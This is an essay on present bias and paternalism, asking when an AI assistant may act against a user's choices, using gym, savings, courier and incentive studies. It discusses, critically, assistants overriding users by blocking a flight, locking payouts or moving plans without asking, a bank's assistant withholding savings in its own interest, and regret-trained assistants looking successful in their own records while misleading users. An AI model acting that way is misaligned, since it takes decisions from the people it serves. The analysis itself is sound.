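The contract makes sense to someone who overestimates how often she will visit. Users predicted 9.50 visits a month but averaged 4.17. At a monthly fee of $80, their predictions implied a price of $8.42 per visit, but they paid $19.18. A member who expects to pay $8.42 per visit has no reason to ask an assistant for a better deal.

Monthly members also put off cancelling. They waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, which at $80 a month cost them about $185. They had paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. Annual contracts expired unless the member renewed, so putting off the decision prolonged only the monthly memberships.

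DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence over two alternatives. People may be overconfident about their future self-control or about how efficiently they will get through unpleasant tasks. A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee to push herself to go, since each extra visit is then free, but she wouldn't overestimate her attendance by more than half. Forgetfulness could explain late cancellation but not the wrong forecasts. DellaVigna and Malmendier concede that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings.

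An assistant with access to a gym member's bank account and calendar could help her without first settling whether she has a self-control problem. It could tell her that she paid $19 a visit over the last three months, and remind her before the next payment that she hasn't gone in six weeks. Moving her to the ten-visit pass without asking would be riskier. If the flat fee was helping her go, a $10 charge at the door would add an immediate cost to exercise, whose benefits come later.

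### An assistant trained for later outcomes

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this rewards replies that please people immediately, even when they bring the assistant long-term goals or difficult personal decisions. They call on providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. A user would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what she asks, a "collaborator" that thinks with her, or a "coach" that challenges her. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of her own goals, and she could always overrule it.

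The paper is an argument and reports no test of such a mode, but it does describe three ways to train one. The least demanding scores individual replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether a reply helps the user consider someone else's point of view. A more demanding method trains a second model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding follows users for days or weeks and favours the conversations that end in less regret or greater clarity. The paper's example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the relationship, and that delay would not show up in a rating of any single reply.

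An opt-in mode respects the user's choice, but it helps only people who ask for it. Anwar and colleagues suggest offering new users a choice between their recommender and an engagement-based one, and they expect people to pick theirs because it serves the goals they have when choosing. That is plausible for someone who foresees temptation, but not for a naive user, who doesn't. Asking every user whether she wants the mode, and walking her through the settings as the phone experiment did, would reach more of the people who need it than leaving it in a menu.

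The mode would also need a way to tell which short-term choices are mistakes. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest looking at what people choose in advance. People should want to allow themselves more time in future with a feature that is merely entertaining, and to restrict one that worsens a self-control problem. An assistant that started playing videos automatically could check whether the user raised or lowered her limit for the following day. A naive user might do neither, so an unchanged limit would prove little.

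A short delay can also bring a choice closer to what the user would want in advance. If temptation fades within minutes, someone who has to wait five minutes before extending a limit decides when the temptation is weaker, and can still extend the limit if she has a good reason. The researchers are still studying how long the delay should be.

### Regret as evidence of a mistake

Regret is easier to collect than advance plans, because the assistant only has to ask the next day. But people also regret choices that were right when they made them. A user who goes to the cinema on Sunday may regret it on Monday because her manager has moved a deadline forward. She couldn't have known that would happen, and she would have gone even if she had no present bias (β = 1).

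Suppose that 20 percent of a user's evenings out are mistakes, and that she regrets 70 percent of the mistakes and 25 percent of the sensible evenings. The chance that an evening she regrets was a mistake is

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.41

Regret doubles the probability that an evening was a mistake, but an assistant that treated every regretted evening as a mistake would still be wrong more than half the time.

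Averages over many users are more reliable. With the same rates of regret, people would regret 34 percent of evenings if a fifth were mistakes and 43 percent if two-fifths were. A company comparing two versions of an assistant could detect that difference with enough users, even though it couldn't classify any single evening. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers can be sparse and biased. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives in the long run, and nobody checks it against later outcomes. That is a fair defence against random noise, which affects both versions equally.

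Tracking regret is a weaker defence against bias, which more data won't remove. Suppose a weekend trip has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10, while staying at home is worth 0. The trip is worth 4 on average, so she should go, though she will regret it 30 percent of the time. If she stays at home, she never learns how the trip would have turned out, and might regret staying only 10 percent of the time. An assistant trained to minimise regret would talk her out of the trip and would look successful in its own records.

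Regret is stronger evidence of a mistake when the user also broke a plan. In the cinema example, suppose the user had planned to work on 90 percent of the evenings that were mistakes but on only 20 percent of the sensible ones. If she regretted an evening and had also broken a plan, the probability that it was a mistake rises from 0.41, based on regret alone, to 0.76, provided that regret and broken plans are otherwise unrelated. The assistant can refine this estimate by checking whether the new deadline was already in her calendar on Sunday.

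## Whose judgement counts when a user's choices conflict

When an assistant treats a broken plan as a mistake, it assumes that the plan was a better guide to what the user wanted than her later choice. Present bias alone doesn't establish this. To justify acting against a user's choice, an assistant needs all five of these claims to be true:

1. Her choice conflicts with a plan she made earlier.
2. The conflict comes from present bias.
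3. The plan has more authority than the choice.
4. Intervening would do more good than harm.
5. The assistant is entitled to intervene.

Measurement artifacts, such as a shortage of cash, undermine only the claim that present bias caused the conflict. An assistant that could measure present bias (β) perfectly would still have to establish the other four claims.

Suppose a user decides in January to save $200 a month for a deposit on a flat, and asks her assistant to hold her to it. In June she tells it to spend all $1,200 she has saved on a flight to visit a dying friend.

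### Whether the plan and the choice really conflict

If she learned of the illness in May, her January plan did not account for it. If someone had asked her in January whether she would go to see a dying friend, she might well have said yes. In that case, her choice breaks the savings schedule but agrees with her earlier judgement, so the argument for intervening fails.

Exceptions like this are hard to recognise from outside. *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2021) gives the example of someone whose diet allows desserts at weekends. An onlooker may think she keeps breaking the diet when she is following it. An assistant could ask about exceptions when the user makes her plan, but nobody can list them all in advance.

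The case is harder if she already knew about the illness in January and decided then to phone her friend instead of flying, because the flat mattered more. In June she hears her friend's voice on the phone and wants to go. She has learned nothing new about the illness, so her choice does conflict with her plan.

Present bias could explain the change. Suppose the visit gives her 10 units of utility when it happens and losing the savings takes away 12 units later, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. In January she values the visit at 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4, so she plans to stay. In June she values it at 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6, so she goes.

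An unbiased user could behave the same way. If she expected the visit to be worth 10 and the phone call showed her it was worth 13, the trip would be worth 10 − 12 = −2 to her in January and 13 − 12 = 1 in June. To tell the two users apart, the assistant could ask the user in June whether she would book the same trip for next month. Because β would then apply to both the visit and the savings, the present-biased user would decline and the unbiased one would accept. But the friend may not live another month, so the assistant would learn little from the answer.

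Present bias can also keep someone from visiting a dying friend. A user who dreads the hospital but would be glad afterwards that she went might plan a visit and put it off until it is too late. An assistant that looked for present bias only in spending would miss this.

### Whether the plan should win

Suppose the assistant somehow knows that the user's β is 0.7. To judge what is best for her, economists often use the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels explain in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2020) that this criterion treats δ as her true preference and any departure of β from 1 as a bias. By this criterion, the trip is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the user is making a mistake.

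One argument for the criterion is that she would weigh the visit against the flat this way on any earlier day, and weighs them differently only when the visit is immediate. But holding a view for longer doesn't make it correct, and she actually faces the choice only in June. Whitman and Rizzo (2015), in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, argue that even if her inconsistency were irrational, an outsider would not be justified in picking one of her preferences as the true one. She could become consistent by always being as patient as she was in January, as impatient as she is in June, or somewhere in between.

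Plans also depend on when people make them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a part of Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment in which workers chose what to eat a week later. When snacks were to be delivered at the same time of day, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Every snack was a week away, so present bias can't explain the difference. If the user set her savings target the morning after an alarming credit-card bill, the bill may have influenced her plan as much as the phone call influenced her June choice.

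Infante and colleagues also describe an alternative criterion by Bernheim and Rangel. It separates the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but that the person assessing welfare treats as irrelevant. If someone prefers one option to another under all conditions, the criterion ranks the preferred option higher. If her preference changes with the conditions, the criterion gives no ranking unless there is a reason to discard some of her choices, such as an impaired ability to process information.

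The exercise example shows how the two criteria differ. The later benefit is still 10 and β is still 0.7, but the effort now varies. The ancillary condition is whether she chooses the evening before or that morning.

| Effort of exercising | Her choice the evening before | Her choice in the morning | Long-run criterion | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Between 7 and 10 | Go | Stay | Go | No ranking |
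| Above 10 | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |

To get a ranking in the middle row, the assistant would have to discard the morning choice, which it could do if she had misread the clock. Bernheim and Rangel also allow it to discard choices that a person made while unable to carry out a desired course of action. Present bias fits that description only if her plan expresses her desires better than her choice to stay in bed does, which is the point in dispute.

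The criterion gives no ranking for the flight either. Infante and colleagues call it "rather unhelpful" in its unrefined form, and a planner who has to pick one policy may agree. But an assistant can treat the lack of a ranking as a reason to leave the decision to the user.

### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Infante and colleagues mainly criticise what they call preference purification, which means working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treating that as what is good for her. They argue that this approach treats each human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

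They illustrate this with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how the fruit would improve his health, but those facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent, and removing Joe's errors would not uncover a preference for either.

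Similarly, perfect self-control would let the user act on whatever she decided about the flight, but she would still have to judge how much a last visit matters compared with a flat.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. Someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity is probably making one. They also allow that a model of conflict between far-sighted and impulsive systems may describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. An assistant could be similarly confident that a user is making a mistake if she keeps incurring late fees while she has plenty of money in her account.

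*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to defend purification without the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on a hidden process of reasoning. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone can't settle the middle row of the table, because a user is coherent whether they exercise whenever the effort is below 10 or only when it is below 7.

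Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice called regularisation, in which an analyst adjusts inconsistent choices to fit a useful model without claiming to have found the person's real preferences. On that basis, an assistant could set β to 1 and tell the user that the trip's drawbacks outweigh its benefits if she gives next year the same weight as today. But it would have no grounds for telling her that she doesn't really want to go.

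The assistant could also ask the user how she regards her own wants. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) discusses people who enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or who dislike exercise and wish they didn't. A courier who cashes out to buy headphones may wish that they tempted her less. The user with the dying friend probably doesn't wish that she cared less about her friend. This question can distinguish the two choices even if they involve the same β and the same payoffs, in which case the quasi-hyperbolic formula can't.

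A user's later choice may reflect a deeper commitment than their earlier plan. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes several layers of preference, from short-term wants through practical goals to identity and values. A deposit on a flat is a practical goal, while an urgent wish to see a friend may come from the kind of person the user wants to be.

Her answers would still need careful interpretation. Ashton and Franklin point out that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it, and that a system could try to change what people want to want. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that how a question is asked can shape the preference someone reports.

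### Whether an assistant can know enough to help

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*, argues in *Brave New World?* (2025) that AI-powered "choice engines" could greatly improve welfare by supplying missing information and correcting behavioural biases, while leaving people free to choose. He expands on this in *Liberal AI* (2026), which connects the freedom to choose with autonomy and dignity. For the user in January, a choice engine might estimate when she could afford the flat at different rates of saving, recommend one rate, and leave the others available.

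*Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* proposes that a good nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". By this test, an assistant shouldn't steer a user toward saving simply because it prefers thrift. But the test doesn't specify when the user should do the judging. In January she thinks she should keep the money, in June she thinks she should go, and next year she may think something else.

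Her later judgement may also depend on what the assistant did. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak. Whether a nudge led her to stay at home or to go, she might later judge that she had made the right choice.

Rizzo and Whitman doubt that anyone trying to correct other people's biases can know enough to do it well. They build on Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners lack local knowledge, such as the circumstances of a particular firm. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that even the people who have it can't easily put it into words. To correct a bias, they argue, a planner has to know what the person truly prefers, how large the bias is, what she already does to control it, and how it interacts with her other biases.

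Biases can offset one another. Suppose the user in the exercise example has a β of 0.7 and overestimates the later benefit of exercise, expecting 13 units instead of 10. In the morning, exercising looks worth −8 + 0.7 × 13 = 1.1, so she goes and gains 2 units on the long-run view. If an assistant corrects her optimism but not her present bias, exercising looks worth −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1, and she stays in bed.

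People also differ in the direction of their biases. Rizzo and Whitman cite a study by Stango and Zinman in which 29 percent of people were present-biased over money and 37 percent were future-biased. For food, 15 percent were present-biased and 7 percent were future-biased. If the money measurements reflected real biases, pushing everyone to save more would have moved more people the wrong way than the right way.

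Sunstein's best reply is that influence is unavoidable. A payout screen has to list one option first, and that option may attract more clicks. A designer who refuses to think about users' welfare still influences them, but with less care. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein also calls for a high degree of personalisation, because consumers care about different things. Rizzo and Whitman were writing about governments that impose the same rule on everyone, and an assistant that knows when a particular user's rent is due has some of the local knowledge that a government lacks.

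The strongest part of Rizzo and Whitman's case still applies to a personalised assistant. More data can improve the assistant's estimate of β but can't establish which of two conflicting preferences is correct. They also accuse Sunstein of assuming away the hard questions, for instance by imagining a buyer who likes two cars equally apart from their fuel economy. Sunstein accuses economists like them of explaining away real mistakes with arbitrary rationalisations.

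*Expert Paternalism*, a law review article, also replies to the knowledge objection, arguing that experts make better decisions than laypeople even when both have similar biases. It therefore compares experts' decisions with the ones people would otherwise make. This argument is plausible for choosing a pension fund, where the expert knows more about fees and returns, but much less so for deciding how to spend a friend's last weeks, where the user knows more than the assistant about nearly everything that matters.

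The possible harms in that case are also unequal. If the assistant pays for a flight that turns out to be a mistake, she loses six months of savings but can start saving again, whereas if it wrongly blocks the flight, she may never see her friend again.

### What people restrict when choosing for others

Designers have to decide which choices to make harder, and their own attitudes may influence what they count as help. Ambuehl and colleagues studied this with 303 participants in Cologne, whom they called Choice Architects. Each one saw menus of three options and decided which would be available to a later participant. One menu offered:

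- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €2 today and €12 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

The Choice Architects could remove an option, or leave it available and advise against it. Their own pay didn't depend on their decisions for the other person. Across four menus, they removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time, the middle one 12 percent and the most patient one 5 percent. When they removed something, they said the smaller menu was better for the other person 65 percent of the time and worse 26 percent of the time.

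The researchers delayed every payment on some menus by a week to test whether worry about present bias explained the restrictions. A Choice Architect who wanted only to correct present bias would have had no reason to restrict these menus. The Choice Architects expected people to choose more patiently from these menus, but restricted them at least as much as the others, which suggests that they disapproved of impatience in general.

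They took some account of what the other person wanted, allowing more impatience when someone said they were happy being impatient than when someone regretted it. But those who were more patient themselves imposed more patience on others. They also tended to assume, wrongly, that other people would choose much as they would, so they misjudged how often their restrictions would matter.

A team of patient, well-paid designers might therefore build a strict savings assistant and sincerely believe the strictness helps users. The experiment can't show how likely this is, because its participants weren't designers and made choices about small sums. Designers can also look at usage data, which should correct false beliefs about what users would choose but won't stop designers from treating their own ideals as everyone's.

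They could use the researchers' test on themselves. Before adding a 24-hour wait to early payouts, they could ask whether they would still discourage people from choosing the smaller, earlier payment if both payments were at least a week away. If so, they are probably objecting to impatience itself.

### Whether the assistant is entitled to act

Some people think an intervention is justified if it does more good than harm. Sunstein calls them coercive paternalists and gives the philosopher Sarah Conly as an example. Antipaternalists reply that people have a right to make their own mistakes and learn from them. Sunstein usually prefers measures that leave people free to choose, though he accepts some mandates, such as seatbelt laws, when the evidence is very strong.

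In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) argue that an AI system assists someone only if it helps her advance the plans and projects that matter to her. Help that ignores those plans can become unjustified paternalism, even when the designer means well. They also object to representing a person's well-being as a single number, because that implies she can trade any part of her life against any other. The calculation that set 10 units for the visit against 12 for the savings relied on this kind of trade, and the user might reasonably reject that comparison.

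Her January request gives the assistant some authority. Sunstein distinguishes making a choice from choosing whether to make it, and thinks others should generally respect a person's wish to delegate a decision. An assistant that moves $200 into savings every month at her request is carrying out her decision. But she was probably thinking of takeaways and new clothes when she asked it to hold her to the plan, and a request for help resisting those doesn't clearly authorise it to refuse the flight.

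The designer could settle the scope of the request by asking the user in advance what should end the arrangement. If the user answers "a family emergency or anything similar, and I decide what counts", the assistant should release the money in June. She could still use the money to buy headphones, but she would have to lie about having an emergency. Ashton and Franklin similarly recommend that recommender systems ask for consent before showing users something likely to change their preferences.

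The assistant's owner may have interests of its own. Sunstein warns that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit people's biases. If a bank provides the assistant and profits from the user's deposits, the bank benefits when the assistant refuses to release her savings, whether or not she does. In January she asked for help with her plan, which didn't give the bank permission to put its own interests first.

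Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, objects even to choice engines that are honest and accurate. It argues that the engine comes to decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference, and that people who keep deferring to it lose the ability to judge for themselves. As evidence, it cites a study by Bastani and co-authors in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments but 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. Schoolwork is a distant comparison, because students practise to learn, while someone who automates her savings may not want to get better at moving money.

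Rizzo and Whitman raise a similar concern about self-control. They cite a study in which people who practised self-control for two weeks then showed more of it in an unrelated area, and infer that outside control could weaken people's self-control by replacing it. A two-week study is limited evidence about an assistant that people might use for years. Sunstein can reply that people don't want to exercise judgement about everything, and that delegating a dull decision leaves them more time for other decisions. The user might be happy never to think about her monthly transfer again, but still want to decide for herself whether to visit her friend.

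## How much evidence an intervention needs

Even an assistant that has its user's permission to intervene can rarely be certain that she is present-biased. It has to act on a probability, and how high that probability should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that she is present-biased, G the gain from intervening if she is, and L the loss if she isn't. On average, intervening is worth

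p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is more than zero when

p > L / (L + G)

The table applies this rule to the weekly exercise class, where the biased user has a β of 0.55.

| Bad weeks | Intervention | Loss if unbiased (L) | Gain if biased (G) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fine of 1.5 | 0.15 | 2.55 | 6% |
| 10% | Forced attendance | 1.0 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 20% | Fine of 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 13% |
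| 20% | Forced attendance | 2.0 | 0.4 | 83% |

Forced attendance needs far more evidence than the fine because it makes the user go even when she or her child is ill. Each extra bad week raises L and lowers G, so doubling the number of bad weeks raises the threshold from 37 to 83 percent. If more than about 23 percent of weeks are bad, no amount of evidence about β can justify forcing her to go.

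Weak nudges need little evidence for a different reason. In the example of daily exercise with varying effort, a push costs an unbiased user push²/40 a day and gains a user with β = 0.6 (8 × push − push²)/40. The threshold is therefore

p > push / 8

That is 12.5 percent for a push of 1 and 50 percent for a push of 4. A small push barely harms an unbiased user, while the benefit to a biased user starts to grow immediately.

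In these formulas, p is the probability that the user is biased enough for the intervention to help. In a normal week, the class takes an effort of 7 and brings a later benefit of 10, so a user with β = 0.9 would attend without help. Forcing her to go harms her as much as it would an unbiased user. The average β in studies of effort is close to 0.9, so an assistant could be right that a user is present-biased and still have no reason to intervene.

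### When to check before acting

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, test first or do neither. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the higher one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

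Suppose locking the courier's payouts would be worth $5 to her each Friday if she is present-biased, but would cost her $25 if she needs the money for a bill. The lock helps on average only if the probability that she is present-biased is above 25/30, or 83 percent, which is odds of 5 to 1. The assistant could first ask her on Monday which payment she will want on Friday. With the probabilities used earlier, a present-biased courier breaks her plan 60 percent of the time and a cash-short one 15 percent, so a broken plan multiplies the odds of present bias by 4 and a kept plan roughly halves them.

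Asking one question is useful only if the assistant starts out between 56 and 91 percent confident. Below that range, even a broken plan leaves it short of the 83 percent needed to justify the lock. Above it, the assistant stays over 83 percent even if the courier keeps the plan. Asking several questions would widen the range, but each one takes another week and tries the courier's patience.

Checking whether a user is present-biased may burden them more than an unnecessary reminder would. If the reminder wastes only a few seconds, the assistant shouldn't collect a month of screen recordings to decide whether to send it. The check also burdens every user tested, including those who turn out to be unbiased.

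### Tests an assistant could run

No single test separates present bias from everything that resembles it. The table lists six that together address the main artifacts.

| Test | What it helps rule out | Cost to the user | Privacy burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same dated choice again | One-day answers that look inconsistent because of doubt or an expected change in cash | Two short questions, weeks apart | Low: two stored answers |
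| Use effort or consumption in the area where the assistant would act | Borrowing, saving and interest rates behind choices over money | Some real work, or days of observation | Moderate to high: calendar, shopping or screen records |
| Ask about cash needs and trust in the payment | Temporary shortage of cash and doubt about being paid | A minute or two | High: debts, overdue bills, doubts about an employer |
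| Ask for a plan before the moment of choice | A steady preference for the early option, or a shortage she foresees | One message each time | Moderate: a record of intentions and lapses |
| Offer commitments in both directions | Agreement that comes from confusion or politeness | A few minutes, and possibly money if the offers are binding | Low: her answers |
| Let a commitment lapse and observe | Crediting a commitment with choices she would make anyway | A biased user may relapse during the trial | Low: the same data as before |

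Asking again about the same dated choice would correct many false alarms, since up to 38 percent of the students whom Halevy's one-day test flagged were time-consistent. It can also reveal present bias that a single round of questions misses. In an experiment with vaccinators in Pakistan, comparing different workers who chose at different times suggested almost no present bias, but comparing the same workers across two rounds gave a β of about 0.90. But an unexpected bill can also turn a patient answer into an impatient one, so the assistant should ask what happened between the two answers.

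An assistant can reduce someone's doubt about being paid without asking her any questions. In an Indian walking programme, researchers sent each participant a small test payment the night before the incentives began, so that everyone had seen the system work. An assistant could arrange for the courier's employer to defer $5 for one day before asking her to wait a week for $100. The Indian researchers also used the balances on people's prepaid phones as a rough sign of how limited their access to credit was. A bank balance could serve the same purpose, but a low one is ambiguous because it could result from either overspending or a late pay cheque.

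An assistant can distinguish the courier's two most likely motives faster by asking for her plan than by watching her payouts, but asking may also change her behaviour. Most participants in Choi and colleagues' study said that typing an intention had helped them, so a user who keeps every plan she reports might keep fewer if she weren't asked to report them.

Since many of the American gym members accepted contradictory contracts, an assistant should treat a user's request for a commitment as informative only if the user also turns down the opposite commitment. It can ask about the opposite commitment hypothetically to avoid taking the user's money, though people may answer less carefully when nothing is at stake.

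If a user keeps doing well after a commitment lapses, she may never have needed it, or it may have worked by building a habit. In the walking programme, about half of the increase in steps remained after the payments stopped. In either case, the assistant can leave the commitment off, but it shouldn't conclude that she had no present bias when the commitment started.

### Tailoring contracts for vaccinators

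Two field experiments used measured time preferences to design or assess incentives. *Using Preference Estimates to Customize Incentives* (Andreoni, Callen and colleagues, 2023) studied 338 health workers in Lahore who give children polio vaccine during two-day drives. The health department wanted them to spread the work evenly over the two days, partly because the vaccine has to stay cold and managers need a steady daily supply.

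For the first drive, each worker used a slider on a smartphone to set a target for each day. The two targets had to satisfy

day 1 + R × day 2 = 300 vaccination attempts

where the researchers assigned R, the price of postponing work, at random between 0.9 and 1.25. Meeting both targets earned a bonus of 1,000 rupees, ten times the daily wage. Half the workers chose several days ahead and the other half on the morning the drive began, when present bias could affect the choice.

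Suppose a worker with R = 1 chose 140 attempts on the first day and 160 on the second. If the burden of work rises with the square of the number of attempts, her discount factor is R × 140/160 = 0.875. The researchers would then set her R at 0.875 for the next drive. Each attempt she added to the second day would remove only 0.875 of an attempt from the first, and the model predicts that she would choose 160 attempts each day.

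The method worked fairly well. After the researchers excluded 13 extreme cases, the two days' targets differed by an average of 10 percent for workers with tailored contracts and 15 percent for those with random prices. Among workers who chose on the morning itself, tailoring cut the gap by about half. The measure matched the domain as closely as possible, since Andreoni and colleagues used choices about vaccinations in November to predict choices about vaccinations in December.

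Much of the gain may have come from knowing the group rather than the individual. When the researchers compared tailored contracts with a single price close to the average worker's discount factor, they found no statistically significant difference. The result also doesn't show that the workers had a self-control problem. Someone who always has family duties on the first day would choose the same uneven split, and the tailored price would correct it just as well. A one-off difficulty, however, would lead to the wrong tailored price, and based on their estimates, the researchers attributed the most extreme choices mainly to such shocks.

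The experiment measured how evenly people worked, not whether they were better off, so it gives no estimate of L or G. The tailored contracts also required more work from those who looked impatient. The worker in the example would now have to complete 320 attempts for the bonus instead of 300. If she had postponed work in November only because her son was ill, the extra 20 attempts would be the result of a false diagnosis.

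The researchers didn't tell the workers that their first choices would set their later contracts, which kept anyone from pretending to be patient. An assistant that withheld this from a person would be using her answers for a purpose she hadn't agreed to. If it told her, she would have a reason to choose 160 and 140.

### Incentives for people who put off effort

Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2024), in *Designing Incentives for Impatient People*, studied 3,192 people in Coimbatore, India, who had diabetes or raised blood sugar. Over 12 weeks, most participants could earn phone credit for walking at least 10,000 steps a day. The basic contract paid 20 rupees, about 30 cents, for each successful day. A "threshold" contract paid the same per day, but only if the person succeeded on at least four or five days that week.

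The threshold works because the worker is impatient. Suppose each day's effort costs her $10 and she gives tomorrow's effort half the weight of today's. Paying her for two days separately requires $20, but a lump sum for completing both requires only $15, because today she counts the second day's effort as $5. When tomorrow comes, the $15 still exceeds the $10 of effort that remains. Unlike a voluntary commitment, the lump sum can motivate her even if she doesn't foresee her present bias.

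On average, people met the step target equally often with or without the five-day threshold, but the threshold contracts paid out nearly 15 percent less. People with above-median impatience over effort met the target on 2 to 3 percentage points more days with a threshold than without one, while more patient people met it on 3 to 4 points fewer. The researchers assigned contracts at random, so this difference shows who might benefit from a tailored contract, but they didn't tailor contracts to each person's score.

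That impatience was hard to measure. The researchers first tried a task similar to the one the Berkeley students did, but many participants were older people with little schooling who struggled with it. The estimates failed to converge for 44 percent of participants, and people didn't do the work they had chosen. Aggarwal and colleagues instead relied mainly on a questionnaire with statements such as "I'm continually saying 'I'll do it tomorrow'". They also asked everyone whether they would rather do more of their walking that day or a week later. This question was closer to the behavior being studied and gave a similar but less certain result.

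Neither measure isolates present bias. Someone who discounts future effort at a constant rate could also score as impatient, and the threshold contract should suit her too. The measures are therefore enough for choosing an incentive, but an assistant that planned to overrule a user would need to know whether she was breaking her own plans.

Impatience over money would have been a poor guide because it was uncorrelated with impatience over effort, and paying people daily, weekly or monthly made no significant difference to how much they walked. An assistant that diagnosed a user from her bank records might have recommended faster payments, which would probably not have made her exercise more.

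It was also unclear whether using individual scores helped. The researchers calculated that giving the threshold only to people who scored as impatient would raise compliance compared with giving it to everyone, but would also raise the cost per successful day. Because the scores are noisy, some people would get the wrong contract, and most participants seem to have been impatient enough for the threshold to suit them.

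Letting people choose may avoid some of these problems. *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2025) reports an experiment that offered 6,800 adults with diabetes and hypertension in urban India a menu of exercise incentives, designed so that each person would prefer the one intended for someone like her. Compared with giving everyone the same incentive, the menu increased the programme's effect on exercise by 80 percent at no extra cost. It did about as well as assigning incentives from extensive personal data. An assistant could similarly offer a few kinds of help and let the user pick one, which would spare her most of the intrusive tests. The menu was designed to increase exercise, though, and a naive user might still choose too little help.

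### Small costs for many people

*Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer et al., 2003) proposes asymmetric paternalism, a rule for acting without knowing who is biased. It favours measures that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to people who don't. This is attractive because, under the threshold formula, a low probability of bias is enough to justify a measure when L is much smaller than G. The assistant can then treat everyone alike without profiling anyone.

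However, even a small L adds up when it falls on many people. Suppose a Friday reminder is worth $1 a week to a present-biased user and costs every user 10 cents' worth of attention. The benefit to a biased user is ten times the cost, but if only 5 percent of a million users are biased, the reminder produces $50,000 in benefits a week and $100,000 in costs. It is worthwhile only if more than 10 percent of users are biased.

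An intervention can do harm beyond the seconds it takes. Edward Glaeser's essay *Paternalism and Psychology* argues that soft paternalism is neither harmless nor obviously benign. He draws on Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, two of Camerer's co-authors, for the idea that it acts as a psychic tax, which makes an activity less pleasant without stopping it. Unlike an ordinary tax, it raises no money that could compensate the people taxed. A courier who has to cash out to cover basic bills gets nothing from feeling guilty about it.

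An average can also hide large losses. If the reminder persuades a cash-short courier to wait, and on one Friday in fifty she pays a late fee as a result, her expected loss rises from 10 cents to 60. The probability of present bias needed to justify the reminder then rises from 10 to 40 percent. A designer using Camerer and colleagues' rule should therefore look for the unbiased users a measure would hurt most and exempt them, for example by sending no reminder in a week when a bill is due.

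### The courier's case decided

The courier asked the assistant to help her save, and she took the early payout eight times out of ten. If the assistant's model allows that she may have been short of cash, the probability of present bias is 56 percent. That is high enough for a harmless reminder, which requires 10 percent, but too low for a lock, which requires 83 percent. An assistant whose model omitted cash shortages would impose the lock immediately.

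The assistant starts with the other likely explanation, a shortage of cash. It asks whether she trusts her employer to pay the later sum, and she says her employer always has. It then looks at the account she has already linked, which requires no new access. On most of the Fridays when she cashed out, her balance was low and a bill was due before the next payday. Suppose the assistant would find this pattern for 90 percent of cash-short couriers and 30 percent of present-biased ones, some of whom have overspent. The probability of present bias then falls to 30 percent.

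On each of the next two Mondays, the assistant asks which payment she will want and then lets her choose. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before to show how the assistant's estimate changes.

| Evidence so far | If she keeps both plans | If she breaks both |
|---|---|---|
| Eight early payouts in ten | 56% | 56% |
| Low balance and bills due | 30% | 30% |
| First plan | 17% | 63% |
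| Second plan | 9% | 87% |

If she says twice that she will wait and then cashes out both times, the estimate exceeds 83 percent. The lock would then be better than doing nothing, provided that nothing else had changed on those Fridays. But the assistant could do better by offering her a pledge that applies only in weeks without an urgent bill and letting her name the exceptions. She could refuse the pledge, and it would protect her from most of the $25 loss if the diagnosis is wrong.

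Suppose she keeps both plans. On the first Monday she says she will need the $95 for her phone bill, and she takes it. The next week she has no bill due, says she will wait, and does. The probability of present bias is now 9 percent, which is too low to justify even the reminder, so the assistant should leave her payouts alone.

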